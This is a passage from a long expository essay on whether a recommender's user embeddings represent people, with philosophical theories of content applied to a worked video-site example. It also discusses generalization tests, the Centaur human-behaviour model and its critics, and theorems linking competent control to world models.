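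Millikan gets from a representation's function to its content by looking at its consumer, meaning whatever responds to it. The philosopher David Papineau explains this in *Teleosemantics* with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys run into the trees when they hear one call and look up when they hear another. The content of each call is the circumstance in which the response helps the monkeys survive, so the first call means a leopard and the second an eagle. In the recommender, the consumer is the ranking step, which multiplies Nora's vector by each video's vector. It responds by showing her chatty videos, and this succeeds when she wants to watch them.

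The best argument that the vector is about Nora, and not just about clicks, is an analogy with the monkeys' alarm call. Natural selection rewarded the monkeys' survival, but the call means "leopard" rather than "climbing will help you survive", because a leopard is what makes climbing useful. By the same reasoning, the vector represents whatever about Nora makes chatty videos successful with her. It can also be wrong, since it would represent her as wanting cartoons if her nephew watched them on her account for a month.

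Training adjusts one vector repeatedly instead of choosing among copies, so one could object that it is not natural selection. Millikan's theory can probably accommodate this, because the vector gets its function from the training procedure, which engineers chose. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes a different objection, that theories of this kind assume a system that already uses content and so cannot explain how representation first appears. This matters less for a recommender, because engineers built its ranking step before training began, when the vectors it used were still random.

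The vector might also be an instruction. Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) compares two uses of a list. An inventory is false if it doesn't match what is in the bag. A shopping list can't be false in this way, because it is a guide to what should go into the bag. Millikan proposes that some representations both describe and direct. Nora's vector might describe her as someone who wants chatty videos and also direct the site to show them. If it only directs the site, it can't be false, even when it fails.

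Ward (2026) adds the condition that a directive state is a representation only if it can help bring about its outcome through different sorts of behavior. A vector that only ranks videos would probably fail this condition. One that also determined when to send Nora notifications and which emails would bring her back would be more likely to meet it.

### Structure that the system uses

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) ties content to its role in explaining how a system performs its *task functions*. These are outcomes that the system can reach in varied circumstances and that learning, selection or a similar process has stabilized. For the video site, the obvious task function is getting clicks.

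One source of content in Shea's theory is structural correspondence. Let $v_i$ and $v_j$ be two internal items, and let $f$ assign each of them to something in the world. A relation $V$ between the items corresponds to a relation $H$ between the things if, for every pair,

$$V(v_i,v_j)\leftrightarrow H\big(f(v_i),f(v_j)\big)$$

Such correspondences are easy to find. Shea remarks that the pebbles on a London parade ground correspond to the towns and rivers of India under some mapping. He therefore requires that the system's processing be systematically sensitive to $V$, that $H$ matter for the system's task, and that the correspondence help explain how the system performs that task.

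Two of his examples show the difference. In a rat's brain, cells that respond to neighboring places tend to activate one another, and the rat appears to use these links to find a short route to food, so the links represent nearness. Honeybees perform similar dances for similar directions, but a bee that follows a dance doesn't compare it with other dances, so the similarity between dances doesn't represent anything.

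Nora's vector lies close to those of people with similar tastes, but the site never compares these vectors when it ranks videos, so the distances between them do not represent similarity of taste. If engineers added a feature that looked up the users with the vectors nearest hers and recommended what they watched, the distances would begin to represent it, even though the vectors themselves had not changed.

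The relation between Nora's vector and a video's is more like the links in the rat's brain. The site computes the product of the two vectors for every video and ranks the videos by it. A higher product corresponds to a video she would like more, even among videos she has never seen. The two vectors together therefore seem to meet Shea's conditions for representing how much Nora would like that video.

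Loneliness is a weaker candidate for what the vector represents. Shea requires the correspondence to explain success directly, not through some other property. If lonely people click on chatty videos because they enjoy them, their enjoyment explains the clicks, and the vector represents enjoyment. Loneliness would be a better candidate if it explained a range of clicks that no single taste could, such as clicks on chatty videos, pet videos and almost any video late at night.

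### The job of representing

Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, argues that theories of content explain what a state represents but not what makes it function as a representation. A compass needle gets its content from its dependence on magnetic north, but it serves as a representation because someone reads it to find the way. Nobody inside a brain or a computer reads its states, so Ramsey's *job-description challenge* is to say what a state does within the system that makes it a representation. He compares a theory that fails this challenge to one that calls an organ a pump when all it does is absorb a chemical. Such a theory may be right about what the organ does, but wrong to call it a pump, since the organ works like a sponge.

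Ramsey thinks many supposed representations fail this challenge because they are only relays, responding to one thing and causing another. He calls this the *receptor* notion of representation, and *Representation Re-construed*, by Akagi, gives the prey detector of a Venus flytrap as an example. Ramsey is equally skeptical of the idea that a network's weights represent knowledge just because they produce the right output. A state does pass if it serves as part of an internal model, as a point on a map stands for a town while someone plans a route.

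Whether a recommender represents its users then depends on its design. If a policy network turns a list of recent clicks directly into the next video, an internal number that rises after chatty videos and makes another one more likely could be just a relay. The video site instead tries out Nora's vector with thousands of videos, most of which she will never be shown, so the vector stands in for her when the site chooses among them. That is close to the job Ramsey describes, even though he concludes that neural network states are mostly not representations.

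Passing his test may prove less than he thinks. Facchin argues that even the most demanding account of structural representation admits some receptors, which are supposed to fail the test. *Structural representations* defends the distinction between the two on the grounds that a structural similarity can itself cause success. The site's case supports this defense, because its recommendations would get worse if the vectors no longer corresponded to people's tastes.

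A vector can also acquire content from someone outside the system who uses it. Ramsey imagines driftwood on an uninhabited beach that happens to lie in the pattern of a route to a lake. The driftwood represents nothing until someone uses it as a map. If an advertiser discovers that high values on one coordinate go with loneliness and targets those users for that reason, a high value represents loneliness *for the advertiser*. If a contented film student also has a high value, it misrepresents the student to the advertiser, whatever it represents inside the site.

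### A shared account

Now suppose Nora shares her account with her flatmate, Omar. She clicks on 80 percent of the chatty videos she sees and 20 percent of the action clips, and he does the reverse. They use the account equally often, so it records clicks on half the videos of each type, and training settles on a vector that predicts 50 percent for both. These predictions are accurate in the long run, but they suggest a person with a moderate interest in both types of video, which describes neither Nora nor Omar.

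Whether the vector is wrong depends on what it represents. It is right about the account, but off by 30 percentage points about each person who uses the account. Under Dretske's notion of information there is no error, because the vector still depends on the clicks as it should.

Millikan's theory appeals to *Normal* conditions, which are the conditions that explain past successes. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* describes them as the conditions under which producer and consumer can each perform their functions. If the company kept the procedure because it worked on accounts with one user each, a shared account is an abnormal case and its vector misrepresents whoever is watching. If sharing has always been common and the procedure succeeded anyway, the vector may represent the household. The company could find out which is true by studying its accounts.

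In a reply to critics, Shea defends the idea that representing explains success and misrepresenting explains failure. A site that could tell Nora from Omar would get clicks on 80 percent of its recommendations instead of 50. One explanation of the shortfall is that the site misrepresents two people as one. Another is that the designers allowed only one vector per account, and this vector is the best that training could produce within that limit. On the second explanation, the fault lies in the design, and the vector is unhelpful but not false.

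*Use and usability* (2026), which compares how several disciplines use the word "representation", argues that misrepresentation makes sense only once we assume a task or a usable format for the information. This helps explain why the case is so hard to settle, since a vector that places a young fan of silent films among pensioners gets his age wrong only if we assume that something is supposed to read his age from it.

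### Why clicks cannot fix the content

Even if each account has only one user, the embedding could represent "will click on this", "enjoys this" or "is lonely". Philosophers call this the *indeterminacy problem*, and their standard example is a frog that snaps at passing flies. The state that triggers the snap could represent a fly, food or a small, dark, moving object. These usually occurred together where the frog evolved, so natural selection had little chance to favor responding to one over the others.

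Training on clicks is similarly indiscriminate. The contented film student gets a high value and clicks on the chatty videos, so training leaves the value unchanged. If the value means "is lonely", it is false about him and will stay false. If the site shows chatty videos to a lonely man who prefers videos about chess, he ignores them and training lowers his value, which makes it less accurate about his loneliness. This is strong evidence against "is lonely" as the content, because training is the process that is supposed to give the vector its function.

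The training history does not settle whether a user embedding represents what a person will click or what they will enjoy. A common reply to this indeterminacy problem uses the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *for* a property and selection *of* things that have it. If a sieve lets only small balls through, and all the small balls are green, it selects green balls, but it selects for smallness. Likewise, training might select for predicting clicks, and pick up facts about people only because those facts correlate with clicks.

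But Artiga (2011) reports in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* that this reply has also come under serious attack. The sieve is also an easier case than Nora's vector, because a ball's color does nothing to get it through, whereas Nora's enjoyment of chatty videos helps produce the clicks. The vector predicts clicks *by* tracking enjoyment, so training arguably selects for both.

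Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, finds that existing accounts fail to solve the problem and offers a new version of the functional theory. The philosopher Frances Egan is more pessimistic, saying in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* that no available informational or functional theory picks out content as precise as people usually assume.

More varied evidence would narrow down what the value could represent. Suppose the site also learned from search terms, messages and the hours people keep, gave the chess fan a high value because of what he wrote at night, and used that value to decide when to send notifications as well as what to show. Loneliness would explain this pattern better than any list of tastes. Faverjon and colleagues' political axis narrows the options slightly, because it is independent of age and gender and so is unlikely to represent either.

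### Tests for neural networks

Philosophers have recently turned these theories into tests for language models. *Representation in large language models* (2025) summarizes three conditions that Harding (2023) sets for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Researchers can check the first two with probes and interventions.

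Faverjon and colleagues' axis passed both checks and probably meets the third condition too. If the researchers moved a left-wing user's position on the axis to the right, she would presumably share fewer of the posts she was shown, and her false position would explain why. Nora's value passes for her tastes but not clearly for her loneliness, because the site may use the value without using what it indicates about loneliness.

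*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same three conditions to a small network that compares pairs of inputs, such as faces. One internal variable normally tracks whether two faces have the same expression, and the network needs that variable to answer correctly. The paper also describes a network that treats two different inputs as the same and then outputs the wrong label, which it says is natural to call misrepresentation. Misrepresentation is easy to identify there because the task depends on whether the inputs match, whereas the site's task has no right answer about loneliness.

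Not everyone requires that a representation be capable of error. *Representation in large language models* argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, so a list of criteria can leave misrepresentation out. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the condition redundant for its own purposes. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers treats it as a check on whether a theory of content is adequate, not as something that determines content. He also notes that theories increasingly combine information with use, since neither seems enough alone.

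### Doing without representation

A more radical reply is that nothing in the recommender represents Nora. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that found their way around rooms without a central map. Layers of simple behaviors connected their sensors to their motors. He argued that intelligence of this kind does not need representation. A follower of Brooks could describe the vector as a link between past clicks and future recommendations.

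That description suits the policy network well but is less convincing for the video site. Brooks's robots could check the room at any moment, but the site cannot observe how Nora would react to a video she has not seen, so it has to rely on something stored that stands in for her.

*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2007; online version 2025) raises a subtler doubt. A thermometer and a rock both carry information about temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of doing so. Even with that function, the thermometer may represent temperature only for the person who reads it. If so, the vector might represent Nora only for the company's analysts.

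Enactivists, who understand the mind as an organism's active engagement with its surroundings, go further. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept genuine content only where there is language. *Radicalizing Enactivism?* replies that this makes the dispute merely verbal, and asks whether they would object to calling the states "schmepresentations". The reply seems fair in Nora's case, because both sides would expect the same recommendations and the same results from any intervention.

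| Theory | What it requires | Verdict on Nora's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske, information | The signal makes the condition certain | Carries information about her clicks but not her loneliness, and cannot be false |
| Dretske, learned role | Learning gave the structure the job of carrying that information | Tracks what she watches, and can be wrong only once learning has ended |
| Millikan | The consumer's success depends on the condition, for historical reasons | Represents what she wants to watch, and can be wrong |
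| Shea | The system uses a correspondence to perform its task | Represents, together with a video's vector, how much she would like that video |
| Ramsey | The state does the job of representing and is not just a relay | Probably passes, because it stands in for her when the site compares videos |
| Harding | Information, use and possible error | Passes for her tastes but not clearly for her loneliness |
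| Brooks | Nothing, since simple links between input and output may be enough | Need not represent anything |
| Hutto and Myin | Language | Represents nothing |

Some of these disagreements depend on facts about the recommender. Engineers can find out whether the site compares users with one another, whether it scores videos before choosing one, and how many people use each account. They could also test whether Nora's value would change with her loneliness if her viewing stayed the same. It would not if the site learns only from clicks.

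Other disagreements are about what "representation" should mean, including whether representation requires language, the possibility of error or a particular history. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce an exact copy of the site's vectors. On Millikan's theory, the copy would represent nobody because it lacks the right history. No experiment on the two sets of vectors could show whether she is right, since both would produce the same video recommendations for Nora.

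## Generalization to new people and situations as the test

Anyone can measure how well a user vector predicts reactions outside the data that produced it, regardless of what the vector represents. This suggests a practical way to distinguish a system that has only recorded which outputs get which reactions from one that has a better model of people. The first should fail on people and situations its records don't cover, while the second should still be able to predict how people will react.

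Three tests go beyond the system's records, each harder than the last. The new-people test uses people who are not in the records but face familiar situations, such as a viewer who has just joined a film site. The new-situation test uses people who are in the records but gives them a kind of choice the records don't show them making. The changed-conduct test checks whether the system can predict how people will respond when it starts treating them differently than it did during data collection.

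### Measuring what a system loses

Even a crude method keeps some accuracy on new cases, so the tests need a baseline. A *nearest-neighbor* baseline finds the most similar cases in the records and predicts that the same thing will happen again. Let $A_0$ be a system's accuracy on familiar data and $A_k$ its accuracy on held-out set $k$, and let $B_0$ and $B_k$ be the same figures for the baseline. The system's score on that set is

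$$G_k=1-\frac{A_0-A_k}{B_0-B_k}$$

Suppose a system's accuracy falls from 80 to 74 percent on new people, while the baseline's falls from 78 to 58 percent. The system loses 6 points and the baseline loses 20, so the score is $1-6/20=0.7$. A system that loses nothing scores 1, and one that loses as much as the baseline scores 0. If the baseline loses nothing, the test is too easy to be informative.

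The score needs to be read alongside plain accuracy, because even a system that guesses at random loses no accuracy. The score also depends on how the baseline measures similarity, since a baseline that looks for people with similar user vectors already relies on trait representations.

A model-free policy makes no predictions to score, but researchers can measure how much reward it earns in the new setting, compared with a policy trained there. Gleave and colleagues' fallen blocker would do badly on this test, since it no longer won most games after the runner trained against it.

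### A few choices from a new viewer

Recommenders face the new-people test every day, as the *cold-start problem*. Matrix factorization has no vector for someone who has just joined, so at first the site can only suggest what is popular. After a few ratings it can estimate a vector without retraining anything else. It keeps the film vectors $q_i$ fixed and solves for the newcomer's vector $p$:

$$p=\Big(\sum_i q_iq_i^{\top}+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\sum_i r_i\,q_i$$

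Here $r_i$ is each rating minus the midpoint of the scale, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is the penalty on large numbers. In the earlier table of four viewers, each vector was a single number, so the formula becomes $p=\sum q_ir_i/(\sum q_i^2+\lambda)$. Suppose a newcomer, Eva, gives the slasher film a 5, which is 2 above the midpoint. With $\lambda=1$, her number is $2/(1+1)=1$, and the program predicts she would give the war film a 4 and the cartoon a 2. If she then also gives the war film a 5, her number rises to $4/3$ and the prediction for the cartoon drops to about 1.7.

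The program can infer something about Eva's tastes from two ratings because the film vectors already record which tastes go together. It has to estimate one number for her, or perhaps 50 in a real system, instead of thousands of separate opinions. The penalty keeps the program's predictions close to the midpoint until she has rated more films.

This shows that the program has learned regularities that hold across people, not just stored what each customer did. The Overcooked agents similarly adapted to partners with unfamiliar speeds. But a nearest-neighbor baseline would also do well with Eva by finding Dev, who gave the slasher film a 5, and copying his other ratings.

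A newcomer who resembles nobody in the records is a better test. Finn gives both the slasher film and the cartoon a 5. His number is $(2-2)/(2+1)=0$, so the program predicts a 3 for everything, including the two films he rated 5. None of the original four viewers liked both, and a single scale of squeamishness cannot represent someone who does.

Matrix factorization fails the new-situation test. A film that nobody has rated has no vector, so the program can't predict how a customer would react to it, even if he has rated many others. A recommender that also uses descriptions could place the film near similar ones, but a customer's film ratings would still be of little help in predicting how he would choose a holiday.

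### When the system changes its own conduct

Economists call the difficulty behind the changed-conduct test the *Lucas critique*. In 1976 Robert Lucas objected to the way governments compared policies using statistical models of how people had behaved under earlier ones. Such a model might show, for example, that unemployment tended to be low when prices were rising fast. But if a government deliberately raises inflation to create jobs, workers and firms come to expect it and adjust wages and prices, so the jobs may not appear. Lucas concluded that a regularity observed under one policy may no longer hold under another. To predict the effect of a new policy, economists would have to model what stays the same when policy changes, such as what people want and how they form expectations.

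A video site can make the same mistake. Suppose it sends each user one notification a week, and 30 percent of notifications lead to a visit. At that rate, daily notifications should bring $7\times0.30=2.1$ visits a week from each user. But users who get daily notifications may switch them off, and then the site gets fewer visits than before. The 30 percent was the probability of a visit given a notification *and* a policy of sending them rarely. The records cover only that policy, so they can't show that the visit rate depends on it.

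Carroll and colleagues tested their human model on new recommenders, and it underestimated how much damage the worst of them would do. Part of the difficulty is that there are no human responses yet to a policy that hasn't been run. The model has to base each prediction on its own earlier ones, so its errors can build up.

### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, the most ambitious attempt to pass these tests. Centaur is a language model trained on Psych-101, the team's collection of records from psychology experiments, which contains more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, written out as text. A typical record gives the instructions a participant saw, then each choice and its result. Binz and colleagues started from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and added adjustable numbers equal to 0.15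 percent of the model's parameters. They trained these numbers only to predict the participants' choices.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments outside Psych-101. In one, players of a familiar treasure-hunting game traveled by magic carpet instead of spaceship. In another, players chose among three slot machines, although the closest training experiment had two. In a third, participants answered questions in logic, a subject the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data.

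The scores below are average negative log-likelihoods, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower is better. The scores are comparable within a row but not between rows, because some experiments offer more answers than others.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
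| New cover story (magic carpets) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Changed task (three slot machines) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New subject (logic) | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for the psychologists' models. Those models are formulas written for particular kinds of experiment, and Centaur beat them in all but one. For the carpets and the three slot machines, Binz and colleagues fitted the formulas to the most similar experiment in the training set. The formulas are therefore the closest thing in the study to a nearest-neighbor baseline, although they carry over a fitted formula instead of copying responses. With three slot machines, the formula did barely better than random guessing, which would score 1.10.

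Binz and colleagues also trained a smaller version of Centaur based on Llama 3.1 8B. It did well on experiments similar to its training data but generalized less reliably to new ones. Much of Centaur's ability to generalize therefore probably comes from what the larger Llama had already learned from text.

Centaur learned to predict people's behavior without being rewarded for eliciting particular responses from them. Because it is an explicit model of humans, testing Centaur can show how well such a model generalizes to new people and situations, but it can't show that training a system to exploit people would create one.

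A later study suggests that training a chatbot to please people can make it worse at predicting them. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled a larger dataset, Psych-201, with almost 26 million responses from 208,021 people. They compared language models before and after *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant and often includes feedback from users or paid raters. Instruction-tuned models predicted people's choices slightly worse than the models they were made from, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations. For models trained to reason, the gap was 0.14. In the Qwen family, the gap grew from 0.02 in generation 2 to 0.16 in generation 3.5.

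This result doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because post-training includes much else. The researchers also measured only the models' outputs, and an assistant might still encode what people would do while answering as an assistant should. Probing the models' internal activations could test for that. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that optimizing for approval improves a system's model of people in general.

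### What Centaur's critics found

Several critics argue that Centaur predicts well for the wrong reasons. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu attribute much of its advantage over psychologists' models to patterns in the order of people's choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. They found that Centaur beat those models even when its input did not describe any task. When they removed the history of choices, Centaur did worse than those models on some tasks.

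Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took this further on four tasks. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four when they deleted the instructions, and also when they replaced the instructions with an order always to choose J. When they deleted everything except the choices, Centaur still beat those models on two tasks. They conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

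The instruction to choose J is a poor test of a human model, because the transcript shows a participant who has been choosing other letters, and a good predictor should discount an instruction that the participant is evidently not following. The result with choices alone is harder to explain away, because the input then contains no description of the task. However, Centaur did significantly better with its full input than in any of the altered conditions, so it does use the rest of the input. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that Liu and Ding had not refuted the wider research program but had done enough to shift the burden of proof.

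The most damaging evidence comes from letting Centaur run on its own output. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) explain why next-choice predictions can mislead. For example, suppose a player chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The first machine pays out more often until halfway through, when the odds are reversed. The player notices after five more turns and switches for good. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a simulation that uses this rule to generate its own choices never switches machines.

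Centaur showed some of the same weakness. It predicted a simulated learner's choices in this game better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted less clearly than Llama, and in some runs it stuck with the first machine to the end. In another game, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur did not do this in its own play, although the game was in its training data. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people in that game (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored in a similar way. Similar totals can come from different patterns of play, but the two studies' findings on exploration seem to conflict.

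Namazova and colleagues also used a card-sorting test from outside the training data, in which the sorting rule changes without warning. A specialist model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did and played more like a person. When Centaur played on its own, it made far more errors than people, both by continuing to use the old rule and by abandoning the right one.

Centaur also fails in cruder ways. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually recall about seven, and that they could prompt it to react in one millisecond. *Centaur: A model without a theory* attributes such behavior to Centaur's lack of the most basic limits on human thought, and adds that even successful prediction would not be an explanation.

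In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) found that other language models came close to Centaur's fit on the treasure-hunting game when given a description of the task's structure. They argue that a good fit is therefore no evidence that a model thinks as people do. This objection applies to the claim that Centaur is a human simulator, but not to the lower grades of human model, which don't have to reproduce people's reasoning.

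Centaur's developers did not respond before publication to Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's study, but their own 2026 study partly addresses it. They tested Centaur on new tasks from Psych-201, and its predictions improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10. Memorized answers could not produce that improvement, but learning a human habit such as repeating the last choice could, because people bring their habits to new tasks.

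Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, report a newer attempt, a model called Chiron that reads some of a person's questionnaire answers or writing and predicts answers the researchers withheld. Its accuracy averaged 50.4 percent across 29 areas of behavior, compared with 39.3 to 41.8 percent for leading general-purpose models. Four of those areas were absent from its prediction training, but the average doesn't show how much accuracy Chiron lost in them. In 15 experiments held out from training, it predicted the direction of 90.5 percent of the effects, so it also has some success with new situations, at least for groups.

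Individuals are harder to predict. When Binz and colleagues gave language models a participant's age, gender, nationality, education and similar details, predictions of that person's choices hardly changed, even in experiments where age is known to matter. The participant's earlier choices in the transcript may already have provided whatever those details would have added. Similarly, the film site doesn't need to ask Eva's age because it has her ratings.

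### Whether wide range means a good model

People's habit of repeating choices is a problem for using generalization as the test of whether a system models humans. The rule that people tend to do what they did last time works for strangers, new games and new products, yet it is a response statistic that contains almost no information about any person. To detect a better model, researchers have to test predictions at the moments when people break the habit, such as the turn on which a player gives up on a slot machine. A model can fail at those moments and still have a high average score.

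Large datasets cause a related difficulty, because a supposedly new situation may lie between old ones. Psych-101 has experiments with two slot machines and with more than three, but none with exactly three. Centaur's success with three may be interpolation, which a nearest-neighbor method with a good measure of similarity could also do. As a dataset grows, fewer situations are far from everything in it, so the new-situation test gets easier for every method.

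A system can fail with unfamiliar people or situations and still have a model of humans. People do model one another, and their predictions fail in unfamiliar situations too. When Stanley Milgram described his 1963 obedience experiment to psychology students at Yale, they estimated that about 1 percent of participants would obey an order to give the strongest electric shock. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 participants did.

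A narrow policy can also contain a good model that it never needs to apply elsewhere. For example, a recommender might accurately track how bored each viewer is but only be able to choose between two playlists. If the site adds a third, the recommender will not have learned when to play it, so its behavior would fail the new-situation test even though its estimate of boredom is as good as before. Researchers could check for such a model by keeping the internal network fixed and training only a new output layer to choose among three playlists. If that took far fewer examples than training from scratch, the network probably contained reusable information about viewers.

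Generalization is therefore a matter of degree, since every method keeps some accuracy beyond its data and even models of humans lose some. A system also has to be rated separately on each test, because it can do well on one and badly on another. Matrix factorization works for most new viewers but not for a film without ratings, while Centaur predicts the next choice in unfamiliar experiments but plays some familiar ones unlike a person. The changed-conduct test comes closest to separating response statistics from a dynamics model, because the records contain no reactions to treatment that nobody has yet received. Even there the boundary is gradual, since a site that has tried sending one and three notifications a week can guess fairly well how people will respond to two without knowing why they switch them off.

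## Theorems that link competence to a world model

Testing a system on new people and situations takes fresh data every time, and a mathematical proof could make some of that testing unnecessary. If any system that controls its environment well enough must have a model of it, then a recommender that steers people well enough must have a model of people. Several theorems support the premise, but only under conditions that people and recommenders often don't meet.

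### The good regulator theorem

The best-known claim of this kind is the title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A *regulator* acts to keep outcomes steady, as a cow's brain keeps its blood temperature steady in changing weather. The regulator acts in each state of the surrounding system, and the state and the action together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes outcomes as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimizes their entropy.

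Suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. If A is at least as common as B overall, always taking the first action would make outcomes more predictable, so this regulator isn't optimal. An optimal regulator's actions in any one state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without doing worse, which leaves a rule that assigns one action to each state. Conant and Ashby call this rule a model of the system and conclude that a successful brain must learn by forming models.

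The word "model" means very little here, because a rule counts as a model even if it assigns the same action to every state. Suppose tired visitors to a video site finish only short videos and alert visitors finish only long ones. A site that matches the length to the visitor has a model. But if everyone finishes short videos, a site that shows short videos to everybody also has one. The theorem also doesn't cover all good regulators, despite the "every" in its title. Conant and Ashby concede that other regulators may be just as successful without being models, though they consider these unnecessarily complex.

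Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), writes that the original good regulator paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has ever seen in mathematics. He objects that the proof gives the regulator direct access to the state, so it has nothing to infer. A recommender can't see who is tired and has to infer it from clicks or the time of day. Wentworth shows that when the state is hidden like this, a simple optimal regulator acts exactly like one that estimates the state and then acts on the estimate. It may still choose its actions without ever computing that estimate.

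### Keeping information for later

Wentworth then finds conditions under which the regulator must store the estimate. The regulator first sees some data about the system and stores a summary. Later it learns which task it faces and must act using only the task and the summary. Wentworth assumes that the regulator acts optimally, that it stores as little as possible, and that the tasks are varied enough that any two different estimates of the state lead to different best actions on at least one task. He proves that under these conditions the summary is equivalent to the full set of probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the possible states.

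For example, suppose a site's data make one visitor 60 percent likely to be tired and another 90 percent likely. If the site only has to choose between a short and a long video, and short is better whenever the visitor is more likely than not to be tired, it can store "short" for both. But suppose it might instead have to decide whether to switch off autoplay, which is worthwhile only if the visitor is at least 75 percent likely to be tired. Since the site doesn't yet know which decision it will face, it must store something that distinguishes the two visitors. With enough such tasks, it must store the probability itself, in some encoding, to make the best choice every time.

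A recommender's user vector resembles this summary, since the site computes it from past behavior and later combines it with videos the site hasn't yet considered. However, the recommender's tasks all involve predicting what the user will watch, so the argument supports only a stored estimate of taste. The argument also concerns the user's present state, so a regulator could satisfy Wentworth's conditions without predicting, as a dynamics model would, how its actions will change that state.

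### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about dynamics. It uses the strict definition of a world model, an estimate of the probability $P$ that the environment moves from one state to another after a given action. The agent is *goal-conditioned*, which means it receives a goal as input and chooses actions to reach it. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state eventually and another at the next step, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's *depth* $n$ is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

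The agent's chance of reaching a goal may fall short of the best possible agent's by at most a fraction $\delta$, called the *failure rate*. If the best agent would reach a goal 80 percent of the time, an agent with $\delta=0.1$ must reach it at least 72 percent of the time. This must hold for every goal up to depth $n$, although the proof uses only a small set of them.

An inspector can recover the probabilities by offering the agent bets. Suppose a simulated app user, when away, returns after 30 percent of notifications. The inspector doesn't know this figure and can't look inside the agent. Each bet covers ten notifications, and the agent's first action commits it to one of two goals, either that the user returns at most $k$ times or that the user returns more than $k$ times.

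| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ returns | Chance of more than $k$ returns | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | More than 1 |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | More than 2 |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | At most 3 |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | At most 4 |

As the inspector raises $k$, the best agent switches sides at 3, so the inspector estimates the probability as 3/10, or 0.3. An agent with $\delta=0.1$ must switch at the same point, because the worse choice always has less than 90 percent of the better one's chance. An agent with $\delta=0.5$ could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the inspector would learn only that the probability is roughly between 0.2 and 0.4.

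More tries give a more accurate estimate. Each try takes two sub-goals, and the first action adds one more, so ten tries need a depth of 21. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P=0.3$ and $\delta=0.1$, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{0.42/0.9}\approx0.68$ at $n=2$ and $\sqrt{0.42/90}\approx0.07$ at $n=101$. The bound at $n=2$ rules out almost nothing, because every estimate between 0 and 1 is within 0.7 of 0.3. A depth of 2 is also too small for a bet on even one try, which needs a depth of 3. At a depth of 101, which allows 50 tries, the estimate must lie between about 0.23 and 0.37.

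The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If a notification has a 1 percent chance of triggering a gambling relapse, the permitted error at $n=101$ is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent could meet the standard while treating the relapse as impossible.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked. For agents trained on 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 at a depth of 10 to 0.032 at a depth of 100. These agents were model-based, so the experiment shows that an outsider can recover a model from an agent's choices, but not that a model-free agent would form one.

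### Agents that look only one step ahead

A second theorem in the same paper concerns myopic agents, which are optimal at reaching states in the next step. An observer can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, except that each probability lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an app can send either of two notifications, and the user is equally likely to return after each. Either choice is optimal, whether the user returns 1 percent of the time or 99 percent. A preference for one notification shows at most that it works at least as well as the other.

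A myopic system may still make numerical predictions, as matrix factorization does, but the theorem shows that it doesn't need them to make good one-step choices. It only needs to rank the options correctly, which it can do using response statistics.

A long horizon doesn't guarantee much either if the agent has only one goal. In the earlier choice between cookery and true-crime videos, an optimal recommender might start with true crime. An inspector who knows the other click rates could then infer that the chance of a click on the second true-crime video is above 50 percent, but not that it is 60 percent. The inspector could narrow down the figure if the agent accepted many different goals.

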